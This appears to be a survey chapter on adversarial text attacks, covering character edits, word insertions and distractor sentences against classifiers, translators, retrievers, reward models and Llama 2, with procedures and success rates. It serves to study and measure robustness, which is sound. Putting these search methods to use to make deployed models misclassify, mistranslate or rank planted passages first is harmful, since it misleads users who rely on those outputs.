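Some replacements strengthened a positive word in a negative review. One reviewer wrote that "enigma" is a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier misclassify the review, though it was still just as negative about the film. The classifier seems to have given too much weight to that one word relative to the rest of the sentence.

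The gap between 2% and more than 90% does not show that word-level models are safer, because the conditions excluded most replacements before the search began and allowed changes to at most two words. Looser conditions would have produced more examples, but also more cases like "good" changed to "bad", where the classifier should change its answer.

### Translation: any damage will do

In an untargeted attack, the tester only wants the translation to get worse. Ebrahimi first tried this on a German–English system, counting an attack as successful if it lowered the BLEU score by a set amount. With a threshold of one point on the 100-point scale, beam search succeeded about 90% of the time. It changed fewer than 3% of the characters, and 60% of the examples had a single edit. Some of the resulting errors were serious:

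- "meiLn Land" instead of "mein Land" changed "fight for my country" to "fight for Chile".
- "Millioden" instead of "Millionen" changed 350 million to 350 billion.
- "RusslaFnd" instead of "Russland" changed "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" to "Local media were responsible for the incident."

But random edits were also far more effective on the translator than on the news classifier. Ebrahimi attributes this to a translation being a complex output instead of a single label. An edit to a news item succeeds only if it changes the predicted class, while an edit to a sentence succeeds if it changes any word in the translation. Even a harmless change of wording can lower BLEU slightly.

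Ebrahimi and colleagues then made the comparison on translations of TED talks into English, with one edit in every word. The table gives the BLEU scores after the attack, so a lower score means more damage. On clean text, using a slightly stronger decoding method, the systems scored about 38 for French, 32 for German and 26 for Czech.

| Edit | French, gradient | French, random | German, gradient | German, random | Czech, gradient | Czech, random |
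|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen using the gradient in German and Czech. The gradient helped most with flips, where the attacker must choose a new character as well as a position. Deletions and swaps require only a position, so a random choice is less likely to be a poor one. Random edits also bring the score down from 32 to about 5, so a better attack can lower it only a little further.

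### Translation: removing or replacing one word

Untargeted scores also don't measure how much an error matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation system mistook an Arabic greeting for a word that differs by one character. It translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Translating the greeting as "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but would not have led to an arrest.

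They therefore turned to two narrower goals: removing a chosen word (a controlled attack) and replacing it with a particular other word (a targeted attack). Both should leave the rest of the translation alone, and the measure of success has to reflect this. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation of the altered text, and T_p a perfect result. For a controlled attack, T_p is T with the chosen word replaced by a placeholder. For a targeted attack, it is T with the new word in that place. The attack succeeds if

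BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

Even a perfect result differs from T by one word, so its BLEU score against T is below 100. Dividing the actual result's score by the perfect result's score avoids penalising the attack for the change it was supposed to make. If the perfect result scores 80 and the actual one 56, the ratio is 0.70, which passes at α = 0.6 and fails at α = 0.8.

The ratio alone cannot show that an attack worked. If the attack changes nothing, T_adv equals T and the ratio is still above 1. The test must also check that the chosen word has disappeared and, in a targeted attack, that the new word has appeared.

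Three German examples show what different ratios look like:

| Change in the German text | Effect on the translation | BLEU ratio |
|---|---|---|
| verdammt → öberdammt | "damn" disappears, and the end of the sentence changes with it | 0.52 |
| Feministin → FbeminisMin | "feminist" becomes "ruin", with nothing else changed | 1.00 |
| Wettbewerb → erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | "competition" becomes "throwaway planet" | 0.70 |

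The last German word is unrecognizable. A high BLEU ratio shows only that the translation stayed close to the original translation, and doesn't measure whether a person could still read the source.

Gradient-guided edits worked clearly better than random edits on these narrower goals. In controlled attacks, they succeeded much more often and with fewer queries, and their successful attacks needed far fewer edits: 1.9 against 7.7 for French, 1.9 against 6.5 for German, and 1.5 against 5.3 for Czech. Targeted attacks were harder. When the new word was the system's second choice for that place, gradient-guided edits still did better than random ones but succeeded less than half the time in all three languages. When the new word was ranked hundredth, the success rate was more than ten times lower.

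Part of the advantage may come from finding the right source word to edit. The random attacker applied the four types of edit at random, without knowing which source word produced the chosen word in the translation. A stricter comparison would confine the random edits to that source word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted damage is a poor way to compare attacks on systems as brittle as these translators, and they recommend attacks with a specific goal. A tester would therefore run random edits of the same type and number alongside any chosen ones. If both produce similar scores, the test shows that the system is fragile but doesn't show that the chosen edits are better than random ones.

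### Damage to the source text

An attack on a translator can look strong because it has damaged the source text. To account for this, *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) adds the similarity between the original and altered source to the relative loss of translation quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A sum above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

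For similarity they use chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. It agreed better with human ratings than BLEU did, with correlations of 0.586 against 0.415 on French source sentences. They then replaced three words per sentence, choosing the replacements by gradient, in a French–English system that reads whole words:

| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
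|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the 10 words with the nearest vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Free replacement looks strongest when only the translation is judged. But one such attack turned "Pourquoi faire cela?" (why do this?) into "construisant faire cela?" (building do this?), which has no correct translation to compare with. Only the letter swaps consistently scored above 1. Some of that lead may come from the measure, since swapping two letters leaves most of a word's characters in place. For Czech and German, the nearest-word replacements scored as closer to the source on a measure that also counts synonyms as matches.

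### Translators since 2018

Random character edits no longer ruin every translation system. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped two neighbouring letters in a growing share of the source words. They then estimated how many points a system would lose on COMET, a learned quality score, if every word had a swap. From German to English, the estimated loss was 65.80 points for a small OPUS model trained only on that language pair, 28.54 for the language model Tower, 18.20 for NLLB, a system for 202 languages, and 4.36 for GPT-3.5. On clean text, all four scored between 88 and 90.

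Size alone does not explain the difference. Two multilingual systems, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion, reacted very differently, and M2M did almost as badly as OPUS. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and likewise found that realistic typos noticeably hurt both small and large ones. When random edits lower a system's score by only a few points, an untargeted attack can do visibly more damage than random edits, so the comparison that failed in 2018 can be informative again.

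## Character edits against models that read subword tokens

HotFlip needs a vector for each character, which models that read subword tokens don't have. A tester looking for harmful character edits on such a model can search over tokens instead or, as most later methods do, try edits and watch how the output changes. By 2024, this kind of search could make BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2 misclassify nearly every text they had first classified correctly, usually with one to four edits. Random typos do much less damage, so a model that copes with them may still fail on edits found by search.

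### Why there is no character gradient

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into subword tokens, and the model has one vector for each. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, show what happens to "boston" when one letter changes. The tokens are written in the notation of BERT, a widely used pretrained model, where ## marks a token that continues a word.

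| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| boston | boston |
| bosfon | bo, ##sf, ##on |

One token has become three, and every later token in the sentence has moved two places to the right.

HotFlip would estimate the effect of this edit by subtracting the derivative for "t" from the derivative for "f". Neither derivative exists here, because the network never receives an "f" or a "t". It has a derivative for every token in its list, so a tester can estimate the effect of replacing "boston" with another single token. But "bosfon" splits into three tokens, and the formula can't compare one vector with three. The tokenizer also splits text by fixed rules, which can't be differentiated.

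A character edit can split a word into tokens that include other ordinary words. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The study also splits the correctly spelled "young" into two tokens, "y" and "oung". Comparing the two cases separates the effect of the wrong letters from the effect of the extra token.

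Extra tokens alone seem to do little harm to chat models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models correctly spelled text split into single characters. Base models, trained only to predict text, could not continue it coherently, but models trained further on instructions could. Typos also add few tokens. In a test in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), they increased the number of GPT-2 tokens by 8% on average.

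### Replacing tokens to imitate character edits

Liu and colleagues' method, CWBA, still uses gradients. It picks the words with the largest gradients, cuts each one into at least three pieces, and searches for a new middle piece while keeping the first and last. During the search, the middle position holds a weighted mixture of all the token vectors, which can change in small steps as pixels can. The search also penalises tokens that look different from the original piece or have a different length. At the end, it draws a real token from the mixture. In one news item, the method changed "economy" to "econ0my", and BERT's prediction moved from Business to Science/Technology.

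On 1,000 items from AG's News, CWBA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, but it changed about 17 characters per item. In Liu and colleagues' check with three annotators, CWBA's edits also lowered human accuracy on news items from 90.3% to 80.8%, while HotFlip's edits lowered it by only 1.78 points. Some of CWBA's successes are therefore probably not valid adversarial examples.

Another weakness of the method is that the tokenizer may split the new word differently from the way the search did, because the tester submits text rather than tokens. This happened with 31.2% of the altered words, though most of the attacks still worked.

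### Ranking words and then misspelling them

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which needs no gradient and is designed for testers who can see only the classifier's output scores. It ranks words by how much they affect the classifier's output, then misspells the top-ranked words until it has used up the edit budget.

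They compared four ways to score a word:

- **Replace-1:** the drop in the classifier's score when an "unknown" placeholder takes the word's place.
- **Temporal head:** the score for the text up to and including the word, minus the score for the text before it.
- **Temporal tail:** the score for the text from the word onwards, minus the score for the text after it.
- **Combined:** the head score plus a weighted tail score.

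The tail score of "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" is the classifier's score for "favorite restaurant" minus its score for "restaurant". A large difference means "favorite" contributes a lot to the prediction.

The misspelling is random. "Team" can become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". One of the two target networks read whole words, so all four misspellings produced the same "unknown" placeholder. Which word was misspelled mattered far more than how. With a budget of 30 edits, misspelling words chosen by the tail score reduced this network's accuracy by an average of 68.05% of its original value across eight datasets, compared with 6.82% for randomly chosen words.

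However, the budget of 30 one-letter substitutions was generous. News items averaged about 41 words, so the edits could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average item. Texts altered to fool one word-level network also worked well against others, reducing accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. This is not very surprising, since a misspelled word is usually unknown to all of these networks.

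TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, adds a ranking of sentences and a choice between misspellings. It first runs the classifier on each sentence separately and starts with the one that gives the original class the most confidence. Within that sentence, it ranks words by how far the confidence falls when it deletes them. It then tries five changes to each word and keeps the most harmful:

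| Change | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Use a word with a similar meaning | silly |

The search stops when the predicted class changes, and fails if the text becomes too different from the original on an automatic measure of meaning. On film reviews, it succeeded every time against commercial sentiment classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft. Human readers classified 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. One of the five changes replaces the whole word, so these success rates include more than character edits.

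Both methods also run on subword models, where a misspelling produces unfamiliar tokens instead of a placeholder. But they rank the words by importance only once, so they miss any change in that ranking after the first edit.

### Charmer

Charmer ranks positions in the text instead of words, and ranks them again after every edit. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, begin with a notation that turns insertions and deletions into replacements. They put a special blank symbol before, between and after the characters. With a dot for the blank, "Hello" becomes

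·H·e·l·l·o·

The five letters now occupy 11 positions, and a text of length L has 2L + 1. An edit puts a new symbol in one position, and removing the remaining blanks gives the edited text:

| Edit | Position and new symbol | Expanded text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4, e → a | ·H·a·l·l·o· | Hallo |
| Deletion | 6, l → blank | ·H·e···l·o· | Helo |
| Insertion | 11, blank → o | ·H·e·l·l·oo | Helloo |

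Every text at an edit distance of one from "Hello" corresponds to at least one such replacement, and some correspond to two. For example, putting a blank in position 8 also gives "Helo", because it deletes the other "l".

The attack then works as follows:

1. Put a test character, a space, in each position in turn and run the model on the result. In "Hello", position 4 gives "H llo" and position 5 gives "He llo". If a position already holds a space, delete it instead.
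2. Keep the n positions where the loss was highest. The standard setting is n = 20.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, and also the blank.
4. Keep the edited text with the highest loss. Stop if the model now errs. Otherwise, return to step 1 with this text, until the budget runs out.

The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the model is wrong when the loss is above zero. For a 200-character item and a 70-character alphabet, the shortlist cuts the number of queries per edit from about 28,000 to about 1,800. The limit was 20 edits for news items and 10 for the other tasks.

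The effect of a space is only a rough guide, since a different character may have a large effect at a position where a space has little. To test the shortlist, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran one-edit attacks on BERT with n between 1 and 70. The success rate rose with n, but only slightly beyond 20. It was well above the rate for the same number of randomly chosen positions at every value of n tested.

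The next table gives attack success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets. The Llama 2-Chat 7B column uses a faster version of Charmer, which keeps only one position per round and searches only within the tokens that seem most important.

| Task | DeepWordBug on BERT | TextBugger on BERT | Charmer on BERT | Charmer on RoBERTa | Fast Charmer on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG's News) | 60.51% (11.75) | 50.85% (19.79) | 98.51% (3.68) | 96.88% (3.73) | – |
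| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 81.39% (3.74) | 68.49% (5.97) | 100% (1.47) | 99.51% (1.76) | 95.47% (2.55) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 71.57% (4.52) | 75.77% (8.16) | 97.68% (1.94) | 97.86% (2.20) | 93.51% (2.40) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 65.67% (1.64) | 74.13% (3.38) | 97.01% (1.55) | 97.24% (1.61) | 97.10% (1.68) |
| The same with three possible answers (MNLI) | 84.88% (2.30) | 85.36% (4.17) | 100% (1.14) | 100% (1.17) | – |

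Charmer succeeded on at least 96.88% of the items for BERT and RoBERTa, and needed fewer edits than the older methods. On Llama 2, even its fast version succeeded on 93.51% to 97.10% of the items, while DeepWordBug succeeded on about half the items in each task.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Llama 2 as a classifier by placing each text inside a prompt and comparing the probabilities of the possible labels as the next token. Charmer therefore needs access to those probabilities, which not every public interface provides. The tests don't show how often a few typos would spoil a longer answer.

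The success rates may include some invalid examples. Charmer limits the number of edits but has no rule against producing another known word. On a task such as MNLI, where one edit usually sufficed, inserting an "s" to turn "he" into "she" could change the correct answer. Invalid examples probably don't explain most of the successes, though. In another test on film reviews, the attack could change only lowercase letters inside words of at least four letters, and could change each word only once. These rules exclude changes such as "now" to "not", yet the attack still succeeded against BERT on 96.65% of the reviews, with 1.86 edits on average. (Charmer also got past two spelling defences, which worked only if the attacker kept to such rules.)

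Charmer's edits, like HotFlip's, were specific to the model they were made to fool. Success rates fell considerably when Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the altered texts on a different model.

### Random typos in recent language models

Most recent studies of how typos affect large language models add errors at random, without looking at the model's response. Scores drop by anywhere from almost nothing to more than ten points, depending on the number of errors, the task and the language.

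*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* simulates the typos people make in 12 languages. Its program replaces letters with ones from neighbouring keys, adds or drops letters, and swaps two letters only if they would be typed with different hands. It changes long words more often than short ones and leaves numbers unchanged. A typo rate of 10% means about one typo for every ten words.

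The effect depended on the task. Averaged over languages, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 on multiple-choice reading questions at a 10% rate. Their scores barely changed on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At high rates, scores fell most on maths problems, from about 40 to 27 at a 70% rate. Larger models lost a smaller share of their score. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

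The same models performed better on these realistic typos than on random edits that ignored keyboard layout, possibly because real typos are common in their training data. Testing with arbitrary letter changes may therefore overestimate how much ordinary typos hurt performance.

In Japanese, one wrong key can garble a whole word, because people usually type in Latin letters that software converts into Japanese characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, with at least one error per question.

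| Error | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | sanka → 参加 (participation) | 0.609 |
| Two keys in the wrong order | sanak → 三亜k (meaningless) | 0.562 |
| One wrong key | nosetu for noseru → の節 ("phrase" instead of "place on") | 0.542 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | sanka → 酸化 (oxidation) | 0.605 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | tanh → たnh | 0.609 |
| Full-width letters | AI → ＡＩ | 0.610 |

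Only the first two kinds of error had a clear effect. Guessing among four options already gives 0.25, so the drop of 0.067 for a wrong key took away almost a fifth of the models' advantage over guessing. Substituting words that sound the same did little harm, even when the result made no sense. In one question, the opening "As of 2024" became "2024 original sin", but a model could still answer from the remaining words. Some of the garbled questions may be hard for people too, so part of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the models.

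A single misspelling in English seems to reduce current models' performance only slightly. *LiteToken* (2026) put one misspelled or rare token into otherwise clean English text and measured a drop of 1.78% for Qwen3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen3-32B. Removing rarely used tokens left over from building the tokenizer reduced these drops to 0.82% and 0.29%. Results for code are less clear. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) found that character edits had mixed effects and word-level changes were more harmful.

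To measure how much of the damage comes from the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Comparing existing models can't isolate this effect because they also differ in size and training. Typos, spacing errors and similar noise reduced accuracy by an average of 15% in relative terms in English, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 68%, and by 21% in the other four languages.

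A byte-level model reads single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it doesn't split a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces. Its drop from noise was still 0.14 in English, the same as with GPT-2's tokenizer, and 0.18 in the other languages. It did better on the kind of spelling mistakes people make, with a drop of 0.04 in English against an average of 0.11. TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer that tends to cut the same word the same way wherever it occurs, had the smallest drop from English noise, at 0.10. The choice of subword tokenizer can therefore make a model less sensitive to typos.

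### Random typos and searched edits

A test with random typos estimates how often a typical typo causes a mistake, while a search looks for the most damaging edit within the budget. The two can give very different results for the same model. Suppose that, for each text in a test set, 10 of about 28,000 possible single edits would make the model err. One random edit per text would then cause an error about 0.04% of the time, so the model would look almost perfectly robust, but a search through all the edits would find one that causes an error on every text.

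Gao and colleagues' word-level network shows part of this gap under a fixed budget. With up to 30 edits allowed in both cases, the figure was 6.82% for random words and 68.05% for chosen ones. The studies of recent language models don't compare random and chosen edits under the same budget. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its failure rate under Charmer is not an estimate for current models. Newer models show small drops with random typos, but that isn't evidence that they would withstand a search for damaging edits.

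An attacker can search for effective edits even when a chat model returns only text. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models to state how confident they were in each answer and used that number in place of a probability. One of their attacks, adapted from TextBugger, removes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much the stated confidence falls, and alters the highest-ranked ones. Another repeatedly tries random common typos to find ones that lower the confidence. Across all their methods, which also include adding trigger words to the prompt, average confidence fell by up to 30% and many answers changed.

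A comparison of random and searched edits should account for the number of attempts as well as the number of edits. Trying 1,000 random typos on each text and reporting only the worst is itself a search, so its failure rate is not comparable to the rate from a single random typo per text.

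## Inserting hand-written phrases into text to be classified

A tester can also add words to a text instead of misspelling the ones already there. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses the classifier's gradients to find which phrases to add and where, and a person then writes the addition so that it reads naturally. A single added word or an invented fact could change the predicted class. But the evidence comes from 26 test cases, which are too few to show how often the method works.

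One target was the character-level network of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, trained to sort short encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. Samanta and Mehta (2017) report in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that when Liang and colleagues tried the fast gradient method for images on text, it produced gibberish that people could easily spot.

### Hot characters, words and phrases

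Liang and colleagues call the characters with the largest loss gradients "hot". Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that a word with more than three hot characters is a hot word, and that hot words make up hot phrases.

In an invented example, a description of a building contains "a historic brick church", with five hot characters in "historic", four in "brick" and two in "church". "Historic" and "brick" are then hot words, and because they are adjacent, they form the hot phrase "historic brick".

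A class's hot training phrases are those that are often hot in its training texts. They are typical of the class and can be inserted into any text. Hot sample phrases are hot in the particular text under attack, so they show where a change is likely to affect the classification. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) summarizes the method as inserting hot training phrases and modifying or removing hot sample phrases. For example, to get a company's description classified as Building, the tester inserts hot training phrases from the Building class and uses the description's hot sample phrases to decide where to put them.

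HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible flip. For hand-written insertions, the gradient only shows which existing phrases the classifier is sensitive to, so the tester has to run the classifier on the finished text to learn whether an insertion works.

### Insertion, modification and removal

Inserting one word is sometimes enough to change a classifier's answer. When Liang and colleagues added "historic" to a text about a company, the classifier labelled it Building with 88.6% confidence. The word is probably typical of that class because encyclopedias often describe old, protected buildings. But a company can be historic too, so the correct label stays the same.

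If it takes several phrases from the target class to change the label, a bare list of them would look out of place, so the writer can work them into an invented fact. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to a description of the APM 20 Lionceau, a French light aircraft, saying that it had appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe. The added sentence contains several phrases typical of articles about films, and the classifier labelled the text Film, although the text was still about an aircraft.

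Modification misspells a hot sample phrase. Changing "film" to "flim" was enough to move one text out of the Film class. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* points out that a spelling checker can often stop such attacks. The checker would not flag "historic" or the sentence about the Lionceau.

Removal deletes a word the sentence can do without, usually an adjective or adverb. Deleting "British" from "seven-part British television series" lowered the classifier's confidence but did not change the class. Removal alone is the weakest of the three changes, because deleting the noun that carries the meaning would often ruin the sentence.

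For one text, only a combination of insertion, modification and removal changed the class. (Liang and colleagues give the classifier's confidence in the new class as 95.7% in one place and 88.7% in another.) As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the correct class leads the target class by 3.0. An inserted fact reduces the lead by 1.5, a misspelling by 1.0 and a removal by 0.8. If the effects are additive, any two reduce it by at most 2.5, but all three reduce it by 3.3 and the target class wins. A tester who tried each change separately would have counted this text as robust.

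### Finding the phrases without gradients

In the black-box version, the tester finds the important parts of a text by blanking them out one at a time and seeing how much the classifier's output changes. DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank words in much the same way, but here a person makes the edits. Blanking out each word of a 50-word text in turn takes 51 queries, including one for the original text.

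Blanking can miss important words when several of them support the same class. If a text contains both "film" and "movie", removing either one may have little effect because the other remains. Blanking out longer stretches of text would reveal this but would require more queries.

### How strong is the evidence?

Liang and colleagues conclude that their method can fool both character-level and word-level classifiers and make them assign a text to any class the tester chooses. The 26 test cases show that such examples exist, but to estimate a success rate, a tester would have to draw texts at random, fix the target class and a time limit in advance, and count the failures.

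They also tested the altered texts on 23 students and concluded that the texts were still useful and the changes hard to notice. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a less favourable result from a much larger test of other attacks, in which 378 adults read film and service reviews after nine programs had replaced words in them.

| Readers' judgement | Original texts | Altered texts |
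|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Thought a computer had altered the text | 21.43% | 60.33% |

When readers suspected a text, they picked out 45% of the changed words. These results don't apply directly to hand-written insertions, since the programs only replaced words and a careful writer may do better. Answers also varied with the readers' command of English. Those with professional proficiency were right about whether a text had been altered 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups. The result of a test with only 23 students may therefore depend heavily on who the students were.

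The invented sentence about the Lionceau makes the description false but leaves its correct class unchanged, so a question about the topic wouldn't reveal the error. That is acceptable in a test of topic classification, but in a test of a misinformation detector, the same insertion could change the correct answer and make the example invalid. The tester therefore has to check that each invented fact reads well and doesn't change the correct answer for the task.

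### What a human writer adds

A writer can fit the target phrases into a plausible sentence, which early programs did badly. Samanta and Mehta's program goes through the most influential words in a review, deleting adverbs, inserting an adverb before an adjective, or replacing a word with a synonym, a typo that is also a real word, or a keyword from the film's genre. It turned "this one is a real winner" into "this one is a real whiner", and "plotless comedy" into "plotless funny". The first edit may reverse the reviewer's opinion, and the second is ungrammatical.

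Relying on a writer makes the method harder to reproduce. When Samanta and Mehta programmed a version of Liang and colleagues' method, it changed the predicted class of only 0.64% of film reviews, compared with 90.64% for their own method. They warn that their version may not be exact, because Liang and colleagues did not explain clearly how to choose and use the phrases. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled writer could achieve.

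The classifier's accuracy fell from 74.53% to 32.55%. The 90.64% might suggest a fall to nearly zero, but many of the changes probably corrected mistakes.

People are not always better than programs at preserving meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to make RoBERTa misclassify film reviews by replacing words. The workers could see which words mattered most and how each change affected the prediction. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, but other readers judged that only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment, so about 28% of the reviews yielded valid examples. TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms, succeeded on 99.4%, and 93% of its successes kept the sentiment.

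This comparison may understate what people can do with insertions, because the crowdworkers could not add or delete words. In a practice task where they wrote misleading reviews from scratch, they fooled the model about 80% of the time. Researchers experienced in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers on the restricted task.

The workers' successful examples that kept the sentiment took 10.9 queries on average, against 515 for TextFooler. But the workers spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes. Because their times varied so much, a result from one or two writers may not hold for others.

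### Insertion by program

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) automated the writing of inserted phrases. The program parses each sentence and finds phrases that it can expand without breaking the grammar. A language generator trained on a large corpus then proposes modifiers, and the program keeps those that most reduce the probability of the correct class. For example, it expanded "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed". If the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and they do, the program adds the same modifier to both so that the correct answer does not change.

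On 1,000 film reviews, the insertions reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.0% to 16.4%. In the successful attacks, the average review grew from 257 words to 291. Extra length does not explain the errors, since BERT correctly classified 87.9% of unaltered reviews longer than 291 words. Most of the altered reviews also kept their correct label. The majority vote of three readers matched the official label for 84.5% of a sample of 200 altered reviews, compared with 88.0% for the originals.

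A classifier that is more robust to replaced words may still fail on inserted ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews before and after each attack.

| Classifier | Unaltered | TextFooler (replacement) | AdvExpander (insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 90.0 | 0.4 | 10.9 |
| Simpler network trained to resist word replacement | 79.3 | 10.0 | 6.6 |

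The specially trained network did better than the ordinary one against replacement but worse against insertion. The two networks also differ in design, so the training may not be the only reason. Testing only replacement would have wrongly suggested that the specially trained network was also better against insertion.

### Insertion into texts that models score

Writers used to have to blend an added sentence into a text themselves, but current language models can do it for them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, inserted random, unrelated sentences into good passages and responses to test three kinds of model: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. They placed some sentences at the start, middle or end, and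 had a language model work others into the text.

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a good text should not raise its score, but it did in 31.2% of cases for the retriever, 21.1% for the reranker and 2.33% for the reward model. These figures count any increase, however small, so they don't measure how often the sentence would change which text a user sees. But the sentences were random, and a search for harmful ones would probably find larger effects.

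Inserting words from the search query is closer to Liang and colleagues' use of phrases from the target class. When Tamber and colleagues inserted the whole query into an irrelevant passage, the passage rose to first place in 4.31% of cases for the retriever and 3.08% for the reranker. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports a similar weakness in language models that judge whether a passage answers a query. The query's words seemed to make these models more likely to label a passage relevant, so the study tested them on random and irrelevant passages with those words added.

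## Writing distractor sentences for reading-comprehension systems: AddSent

AddSent inserts a sentence into a passage; the sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Rules draft the sentence and crowdworkers correct it, so the tester doesn't need a skilled writer. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems this way, and the mean F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human readers' F1 score fell by 3.4 points when the added sentence was picked at random from the approved set.

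### The four steps

Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

In step 1, a program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word that has the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar contexts lie close together. If none of the 100 nearest words has the same part of speech, the program uses the closest word anyway. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program can't change any word, it leaves the passage unchanged.

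**Step 2 is to choose a fake answer.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer, mostly from the labels a standard language-processing program gives to named entities and parts of speech. They picked one fake answer for each type by hand. A person's name, for example, always becomes "Jeff Dean". In the ABC question, the program labelled the correct answer as a proper noun but didn't recognise it as a named entity, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

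**Step 3: turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules convert questions into statements according to their grammar. One rule changes "What [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]." For the altered question, this rule produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

**In step 4, people repair the draft sentences.** The drafts can be clumsy or ungrammatical because the rules don't cover every question and the program sometimes misreads the grammar. Five crowdworkers independently correct each draft, producing up to five versions. Three other workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. If no version remains, the passage stays unchanged.

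Only the drafts of the sentences were generated automatically, although Jia and Liang describe the final sentences that way too. Workers edited the drafts and sometimes changed the content. For a question about the "Kalven Report", one edited sentence discussed "The statement Kalven cited". For "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption".

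Later tests often use the program alone to write distractor sentences. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023), the sentence added for a question about the name of the water body to the east is "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west." Another added sentence is "The desert of edmonton desert is to the north near Burbank." Scores on sentences like these aren't directly comparable with AddSent scores, because the odd wording may affect a system's answers.

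### Why the sentence goes at the end

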